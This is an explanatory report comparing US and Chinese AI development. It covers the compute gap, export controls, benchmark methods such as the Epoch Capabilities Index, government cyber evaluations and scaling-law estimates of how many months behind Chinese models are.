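# Why Chinese AI capability has not fallen in proportion to the compute gap

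## What do the compute gap and the capability gap mean?

Developing large AI models takes enormous amounts of calculation on specialised chips, most of which are in the United States. American developers have at least ten times the computing power, or compute, of their Chinese rivals, yet the best Chinese models have stayed only about half a year behind the best American ones. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, puts the compute gap at roughly 16 times and the capability gap at about six months.

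It is hard to tell whether these two numbers are puzzling together. The compute gap is a ratio and the capability gap is a length of time, so the numbers alone don't show how many months of lead a sixteenfold compute advantage should produce. The ratio also varies considerably depending on whether one compares countries, companies or single models, and the number of months depends on whether one looks back or ahead.

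### The developers

The main American developers are OpenAI (the GPT models and ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. The Chinese developers are a mix of large technology companies and start-ups. Most of them publish the weights (parameters) of their best models, so anyone can download and run the models.

- DeepSeek is the start-up whose R1 model, in January 2025, rivalled the best American models on some tests and wiped almost $600 billion off the value of the chip designer Nvidia in a day.
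- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models.
- Moonshot AI is a start-up known for Kimi. Its Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it by far the largest open-weight model, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models and has close ties to Tsinghua University.
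- MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that makes language models and video generators.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a chatbot, Doubao, with about 380 million monthly users.

They are small businesses by American standards. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. (Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI, and much of what anyone knows about either gap comes from its estimates.)

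### Where the compute goes

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and adjusts the parameters to make it better at predicting the next token. In post-training, developers make this text predictor useful by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

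A trained model still needs chips every time it answers. This run-time compute, also called inference compute, grows with the number of users and with the length of the reasoning the model writes before it replies. The same model often gives a better answer when it uses more compute on it.

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per token for each parameter used on that token. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, uses 37 billion parameters on each token. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which by this rule corresponds to about 15 trillion tokens.

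The usual unit for the computing power of a whole fleet of chips is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines a chip's value in this unit as its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, is worth about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak speed, so it ignores differences in memory, networking and software, which can matter a lot in practice.

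The training run that produces a released model uses only a small part of its developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates, from the electric power of the data centres OpenAI rents, that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, the whole fleet could complete DeepSeek-V3's training in under an hour and a half. It could complete GPT-5's in a little over a day, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the compute used. No one could use all those chips for a single run, but the orders of magnitude are right.

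The compute not used for final training runs goes to serving users and to experiments, which test which designs, data and training methods work, and whether they still work at larger scale. Experiments take most of the compute spending at AI labs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on them than on final runs. A developer with a tenth of the compute can therefore still carry out a respectable final run, but it can run fewer experiments to work out what should go into it and has fewer chips left to serve customers.

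### Three compute gaps

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the American share at roughly 75%.

These figures count chips by location, which can differ from who uses them. If an American cloud company owns a chip in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chip is Malaysian by location and American by ownership, but it counts as Chinese when explaining how good Chinese models are. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all their compute. A good part of the American total is unrelated to frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). Epoch AI estimates that the five American developers with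 the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other systems, such as advertising and recommendations.

The gap between companies bears more directly on who can build the best model, and it is wider than the gap between countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (autumn 2026) gives IFP's estimate that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute available as the Chinese labs, counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' figure of 16 presumably comes from the same estimate, but 80,000 Hours applies it to the two countries, for which Epoch AI's customs data would give a ratio of seven.

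The gap between individual companies can be larger. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. This compares spending rather than chips, and it sets a leading American lab against two small start-ups, so it does not measure the gap between Anthropic and ByteDance.

The third gap, between single training runs, is the one people usually have in mind when they call a Chinese model cheap. It is also the slipperiest. These are some of Epoch AI's estimates for models of 2025:

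| Model | Developer | Version released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | speculative |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | confident |

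GPT-5 used about four times as much compute as Qwen3-Max and about 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. Grok 4 used nearly 150 times as much as DeepSeek-V3, but Epoch AI suspects that xAI's models were inefficient for their size, so this ratio probably has more to do with xAI than with any difference between the US and China. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for most of the American models on its list.

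### Export controls since 2022

The gap has several causes, money among them, but American law is the one that Chinese developers cannot buy their way out of, at least not legally. The main steps were these:

- October 2022: the US Commerce Department barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and of key tools for making such chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that calculates as fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.
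- October 2023: Commerce tightened the limits so that they caught the H800 as well. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, is far slower at calculation but has plenty of fast memory, which suits it better to running models than to training them.
- December 2024: the controls spread to high-bandwidth memory, a component that Chinese makers of AI chips largely had to import.
- April 2025: Washington began to require a licence for the H20, and official Nvidia exports to China paused, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* recounts. The government relented that summer, but by then Beijing was discouraging purchases.
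- January 2026: a new rule opened the way for exports of the H200, a much stronger chip. Chinese customs officials at first blocked it, according to reports that TIME cited. IFP later put the number of H200s made for China at 250,000.
- November 2026: Commerce tightened the rules for data centres that lend compute to Chinese companies, as reported by Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Until then the controls had mostly governed the sale of chips, and Chinese developers could rent abroad what they could not import.

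Smugglers have moved chips into China throughout, and Epoch AI's count of chips by owner leaves those out.

### Two ways to state a lag

The capability lag is usually a backward-looking measure: the number of months since the best American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. A forward-looking measure would be how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. scaling01 draws this distinction, but people who quote a lag often leave it out.

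Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's models gain one point a month on some test. The leader releases models scoring 100 in January, 104 in May, 108 in September and 112 the following January, when the follower releases a model that scores 106. The leader's trend passed 106 in July, so the backward-looking lag is six months. If the follower also gains a point a month, it will reach 112 in another six months, and the two measures agree. If a shortage of chips holds it to half a point a month, it will need twelve months, even though the backward-looking lag on the day of release is still six.

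The example also shows that a published lag can depend heavily on which release it is counted from. The leader never released a model that scored exactly 106, so the lag is four months if counted from its first model to score higher (September) and eight if counted from its last model to score lower (May). Fitting a smooth trend through the leader's scores avoids this choice but could hide a real jump.

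For real models, the backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ widely. Looking back, scaling01 put Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. The forward-looking forecast is that China would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April 2026 release, if the best Chinese models stay on their trend. Most published lags, including Epoch AI's average of seven months since 2023, are backward-looking, and "lag" on its own means the backward-looking kind from here on.

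### One score out of many benchmarks

No single benchmark can compare models released years apart, because new models all score near 100% on the old benchmarks and old models score near zero on the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scale behind Epoch AI's seven-month figure, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, 41 in the version that Epoch AI's *Overview* describes.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which expresses how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the score one should expect is

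expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In Epoch AI's example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On WeirdML (slope 0.08), a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI (slope 0.21), the same two models should score 25% and 72%.

A statistical procedure then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. If one model has results on an old test and a middling one, and another has results on the middling test and a hard one, the shared test places both models on the same scale. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The procedure uses no release dates or compute figures, so neither the lag nor the compute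 gap is built into the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind, describes the full method.

The index's zero point and the size of its points are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index came out, a five-point difference corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete.

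Single scores are fairly uncertain. In Epoch AI's table from the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 144.6, with a range from 141.0 to 147.2. OpenAI's models gain about 14 points a year on scaling01's trend line, so that six-point range equals about five months of progress, nearly as much as the lag itself. A lag averaged over many models is more reliable than one computed from a single new release.

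The errors may all lean the same way, in which case averaging does not cancel them out. Developers can tune their models to do well on known benchmarks, which makes the models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Since most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, the true lag could be longer than the index suggests.

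## How far behind are Chinese models, and on which tests?

According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese models since 2023 have been an average of seven months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a range of 4 to 14 months. On other tests, recent models have been from about one month to more than seven months behind. The gap is smallest on human votes and popular public tests, and usually larger on tasks that take many steps or that the models' developers could not practise on.

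### The lag on the broad index

Epoch AI's newer comparison is between open-weight models from any country and closed ones. The leading open-weight models are nearly all Chinese, so it is a reasonably good proxy for the gap between China and the US. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points. Including closed Chinese models would probably not change this much, because the April preview of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, while Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released the same day, scored 151.6.

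The individual scores suggest lags slightly longer than four months. Each lag in the table starts from the first American model to score higher. The Kimi K3 row uses a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated from early test results.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First American model to score higher | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 (April 2025) | 7.5 |
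| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 155.5 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4.4 |

The lag shrank by three months in little more than half a year, but this overstates the trend because the lag had been growing just before. An Alibaba model had already scored 145.8 in July 2025, and the best Chinese score rose by less than a point between then and December, so the lag grew by almost a month every month. The Kimi models then reversed that increase.

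The scores are also too uncertain to support a decimal place. Kimi K2.6's score range is 148.4 to 159.3. The top of that range would put it level with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later, and the bottom would put it behind GPT-5, then eight months old. For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimates a lag of 6.1 months by comparing smooth trend lines instead of neighbouring models.

Eight points is also a bigger gap than "four months" suggests. It is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI more than eight months. At the pace scaling01 measured for Moonshot, 13.8 points a year, gaining eight points would take about seven months.

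### The 2.7% gap

The best-known figure for the gap is much smaller than any of these. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the difference between the best American and the best Chinese model at 2.7%. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), that figure comes from ratings on Arena, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 in March 2026 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464.

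Arena is a website where people type a request, read the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings of the kind chess players have. As on the ECI, the zero point is arbitrary and only the difference between two ratings predicts anything. Leaving ties aside, the chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote is

1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

With a difference of 39 points, voters should prefer the American model about 55.6% of the time.

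The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, but this percentage is meaningless because Arena's rating scale has an arbitrary zero point. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the gap would become 39 divided by 464, or 8.4%. The Next Web also says the gap fell from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Those earlier figures are differences in scores on ordinary benchmarks, so they can't be compared with a percentage of an Arena rating.

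The 56% is a valid measure of voters' preferences. If both models answer an everyday question correctly, the voter has to choose on tone or layout, so collecting more of these votes will not show which model can solve a harder problem.

Bloomberg Intelligence made a similar calculation in October 2026, reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). It found a 3% gap on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, where Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1. LiveBench does have a meaningful zero, but both models are near the top of the scale, where percentage differences are necessarily small. DeepSeek's model missed 14% more marks than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6). Converting either percentage into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 81.1.

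### Kimi K3 on popular and unpopular tests

Kimi K3 is the strongest case that China has caught up. In July 2026 it took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), ahead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In Arena's text ranking it beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

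It also came third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many benchmarks and averages the results. Based on that index, scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 months using trend lines. The same model was 4.4 to 6.1 months behind on the ECI.

The two indices weight different skills. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so scaling01 reads it as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems right. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot's own selection had a similar emphasis, with 24 of the 35 testing vision or agent tasks. None tested cyber skills or very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them.

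Kimi K3 did badly in mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025. That puts it more than seven months behind, though how much more is unclear.

Leaderboard ranks are an even poorer guide than scores, because a model can fall in rank without getting any worse. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September because several American developers had released new models. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, but no model since then has led it for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI.

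### American government tests

A test is harder to prepare for if nobody outside the testing organisation has the questions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, uses some tests of this kind alongside public ones. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

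| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 99 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public coding test) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| PortBench (private coding test) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 | no result |
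| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 39 |

The Chinese models match or come close to Opus 4.6 in the top three rows but are mostly far behind in the bottom three.

PortBench, CAISI's own benchmark, gives the model a working command-line program to rewrite in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. ARC-AGI-2 asks the model to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Its puzzles are "semi-private", meaning that a limited number of outside parties may have seen them. The cyber test is public, but its 285 challenges are difficult. In each one, the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

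CAISI combined the results using a method related to the one behind the ECI, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, close to GPT-5 from August 2025, which makes the lag about eight months. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

On this scale, as on Arena's, 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in odds. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore means that its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. The 39-point gap on Arena means that the higher-rated model has odds of 1.25 to one of winning a vote. The two comparisons involve different models and measure different things, but the contrast gives some idea of how large a difference in ability preference votes can fail to show.

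In DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. That puts it two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose, compared with eight months on CAISI's.

CAISI is a US government agency and not a neutral judge of Chinese technology. It would probably have measured a shorter lag if less of its test suite had covered cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also ran the model on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score, so a faulty set-up is unlikely.

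GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did better. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored 42%, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6, and did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. It got near-perfect maths scores with a special prompt from Z.ai, and scores 5–10% lower without it.

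CAISI also saw little progress in Chinese models in late 2025. That November, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

### British tests and long tasks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier on cyber skills, with separate results for short and long tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and puts the lag at four to seven months. In AISI's unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind.

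The short tasks are 70 exercises in skills such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking codes. Some require only a little technical background, while others require a decade of experience. Each model gets five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

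The long task is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber skills even when new.

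Both Chinese models are therefore two or three months further behind on the long task than on the short ones. AISI treats the long-task result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks for this kind of test. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to carry out the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the best American models a little. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had done so in six and seven of ten.

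The joint assessment also used ExploitBench, in which a model has to build an attack from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The assessment doesn't convert these results into a lag in months. In CAISI's July tests, GPT-5.5 had scored 41% on ExploitBench, so Kimi K3 was probably still behind a model that was almost three months old. But GLM-5.2's score differed by a few points between the two reports, so the runs may not be strictly comparable.

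Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. On a version of the ECI restricted to cyber tests, it matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI. This gap covers only cyber skills, though Ahmed presents it as a gap in overall intelligence.

These results may differ from what users would notice. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do, so an attacker would get less help from those models than the scores imply.

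### Tuning to the benchmarks

The gap between public and private tests looks like evidence that Chinese developers train their models for the benchmarks. Tests with yearly editions can be used to check this. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, has new problems every February, so a model that finished training before February 2025 could have seen the 2024 problems and their solutions but not the 2025 ones. If training on the 2024 problems raised its score on them, it should score lower on the 2025 edition.

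In Artificial Analysis's runs of the two editions, seven Chinese entries lost an average of 21% of their 2024 score (13.7 points), and 12 Western ones lost an average of 10% (4.5 points). For example, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 89.3 to 76.0, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 88.7 to 87.7. The 2025 problems were no harder for people, who did about 4% better on them than on the 2024 problems.

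The evidence is not strong, however. If there were no real difference between Chinese and Western models, a difference this large would still appear by chance about 9% of the time. The seven Chinese entries include two for Kimi K2 and two versions of DeepSeek-V3, so fewer than seven are independent. Alibaba's Qwen3 lost only two points, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started slightly lower, lost nine. Some of the models may also have finished training late enough for their training data to include both editions.

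Other groups' runs of the same two exams show a smaller difference between Chinese and Western models. In scores from GAIR, a research group, the Chinese models lost 19% and the Western ones 16%. In scores from the testing company Vals AI, the losses were 11.2% and 10.8%, which is almost no difference. Both sets of scores are noisy because they include many weak models, but they do not support a large effect.

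Eleven of the 12 Western models in the Artificial Analysis data also did worse on the new problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lost 21% of its score, the same as the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Even a clear difference between Chinese and Western models would not prove that any developer trained on the test, because a model that is worse at unfamiliar problems would show the same drop.

CAISI's scores allow a rougher check on newer models. Between the public coding test and the private one, DeepSeek V4 Pro drops 30 points and GLM-5.2 drops 34, while GPT-5.5 drops only three. Tuning would produce a gap like this, but at least part of it must come from the tests, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, drops 32 points and scores close to DeepSeek V4 Pro on most of the other tests as well. The public tests have become too easy to separate a middling model from a strong one, while the private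 tests are still hard enough to do so.

Chinese and American companies both tune models for benchmarks. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, argues in *GLM-5.3*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, that subtle tuning is standard at a remarkable number of companies, many of which buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. He considers Z.ai's published scores genuine but expects GLM-5.3 to be good at a narrower range of tasks than Claude Fable or GPT Sol. Training on another model's outputs could also make a model's abilities uneven in this way.

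If all developers tune their models to benchmarks, tuning inflates all the scores and distorts the measured lag only to the extent that Chinese developers do more of it. They may do somewhat more. The safest response is to discount the benchmarks that developers choose to report and give the most weight to tests with private questions or tasks too long to memorise.

### Models that American developers hold back

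Published estimates of the lag use release dates, but a developer may have a model for months before releasing it. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to selected partners. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Scaling01 estimates an ECI of 161 for Mythos Preview and gives 160 for Fable 5.

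This doesn't change Kimi K3's measured lag, because Kimi K3 is well below both and the American models it matches were already public. But when a Chinese model reaches about 160, the lag counted from Fable 5 will be three and a half months shorter than the lag counted from the day Anthropic's staff could use a model of that level.

Chinese developers also finish their models some time before release, so only the difference in waiting time matters when estimating the true lag. American companies probably wait longer. Scaling01 thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the lag, and suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back finished models in July because they were unsure how the government would treat them. Kimi K3's fall from third place to ninth within two months is consistent with that suspicion, since models released by mid-September were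 presumably far along in development in July. But the normal pace of new releases could also explain the fall.

### The lag in late 2026

The latest scores look worse for China. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Ahmed. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July, Kimi K3 had been third.

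Those 18 points cannot be converted into months the way scaling01 did for July. Artificial Analysis had since changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Some of the new gap therefore comes from the change in method. The rest is real, since the American companies had also released much better models.

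The table below shows the lags by type of test. "More than" marks cases where the Chinese model scored below the older American model, so the comparison gives only a minimum lag.

| Type of test | Chinese model | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own choice of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 2 | DeepSeek's results, cited by CAISI |
| Everyday usefulness (Artificial Analysis, July 2026) | Kimi K3 | 1.2–2.9 | scaling01 |
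| Broad index (ECI) | Kimi K3 | 4.4–6.1 | scaling01 |
| Broad government suite | GLM-5.2 | about 6 | CAISI |
| Broad government suite | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 | CAISI |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–5 | AISI |
| Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Barry |
| Long cyber attack | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 | AISI |
| Long cyber attack | DeepSeek V4 Pro | more than 7 | AISI |
| Private coding test (PortBench) | GLM-5.2 | more than 4 | CAISI |
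| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | more than 2 | CAISI |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | Kimi K3 | more than 7 | scaling01 |

A lag of five to eight months is defensible for general capability in late 2026. The lower end is about where Kimi K3 stood on the ECI, and the upper end is CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some estimates are slightly lower, such as Mozilla's September figure of four months for open-weight models, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. None of these figures includes Kimi K3.1 Pro or the American models of the autumn, and the November scores point more towards eight months than five.

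## How long a lag should the compute gap produce?

Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of capability. A sixteenfold advantage is only four doublings, which should put American developers about 10 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers if their methods are equally good. Epoch AI puts the average measured lag at seven months.

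This leaves a factor of about 2.5 to 4 in compute to explain, much less than the raw compute gap suggests. On some defensible assumptions, there is almost nothing to explain.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how well a model will predict text, given its size and the amount of text it trains on. Researchers find it by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla:

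loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The 1.69 would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. The other two terms shrink slowly as the developer adds parameters and data. Doubling the data cuts the last term by only 18%.

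DeepMind's results suggested using about 20 tokens per parameter. At six operations per token for each parameter, that fixes the size of the model and the amount of data for any compute budget. Here are two runs that differ by a factor of 16:

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Parameters | 289 billion | 1.15 trillion |
| Training tokens | 5.8 trillion | 23 trillion |
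| Loss due to limited size | 0.052 | 0.032 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.110 | 0.074 |
| Total loss | 1.85 | 1.80 |

Sixteen times the compute lowers the loss by about 3%. Even the part of the loss that more compute can reduce, everything above 1.69, falls by only a third. Both runs are far larger than the ones DeepMind fitted the curve to, so the flatness of the curve matters more than the exact figures, which are only illustrative.

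A difference of 0.05 compounds into a large one over a passage of text. The smaller model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 15.7%, and the larger model gives it 16.6%, which is 5.6% higher in relative terms. Over 100 tokens, the larger model gives the whole passage a probability about 240 times as high. Both models can finish a common phrase, so the advantage is probably concentrated in a few harder tokens, such as those in the result of a calculation or the line of code that fixes a bug.

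Long tasks also magnify small differences between models. Suppose one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 99%. If a single mistake ruins a 100-step task, the first model succeeds 13% of the time and the second 37%.

Loss is therefore a poor guide to how much more capable the larger model is. No reliable formula converts a loss of 1.80 into a score on a coding test. It is easier to compare developers by the lag in months.

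### From compute to months

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, adopting it doubles a developer's effective compute without any new chips.

Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute, that both sides have the same algorithms at the same time, and that the follower always has 1/R of the leader's physical compute. The follower then also has 1/R of the leader's effective compute. The lag is however long it took the leader's effective compute to grow by a factor of R:

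lag in years = ln(R) / (g_c + g_a)

Here g_c is the yearly growth of compute and g_a is the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency, both as natural logarithms.

If compute grows fivefold a year, roughly the pace of the largest training runs in recent years, g_c is ln(5), or 1.61. If efficiency triples every year, g_a is ln(3), or 1.10. The leader's effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, so a compute gap of 16 produces a lag of 2.77 / 2.71 years, or just over 12 months. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, effective compute grows thirtyfold and the lag is about 10 months.

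The formula gives a much longer lag if algorithms don't spread. Suppose Chinese developers had to discover every improvement themselves, and could do so only once they had as much compute as American developers had when they discovered it. The lag would then be the time Chinese compute takes to grow 16-fold. At fivefold growth a year, that is ln(16) / ln(5) years, or about 21 months.

The answer must be somewhere in between, because copying takes time. At the threefold rate, each month that a new algorithm takes to reach China adds about 0.4 months to the lag. Epoch AI points out that even a company that could copy an innovation on the day of release would have to train a new model, which might take three months. Those three months alone would add about 1.2 months to the lag.

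The table shows the expected lag in months for other compute gaps:

| Compute gap | Shared algorithms, efficiency 3x a year | Shared algorithms, efficiency 6x a year | Algorithms don't spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 10.3 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| 16 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 15.4 | 12.2 | 25.8 |
| 160 | 22.5 | 17.9 | 37.8 |

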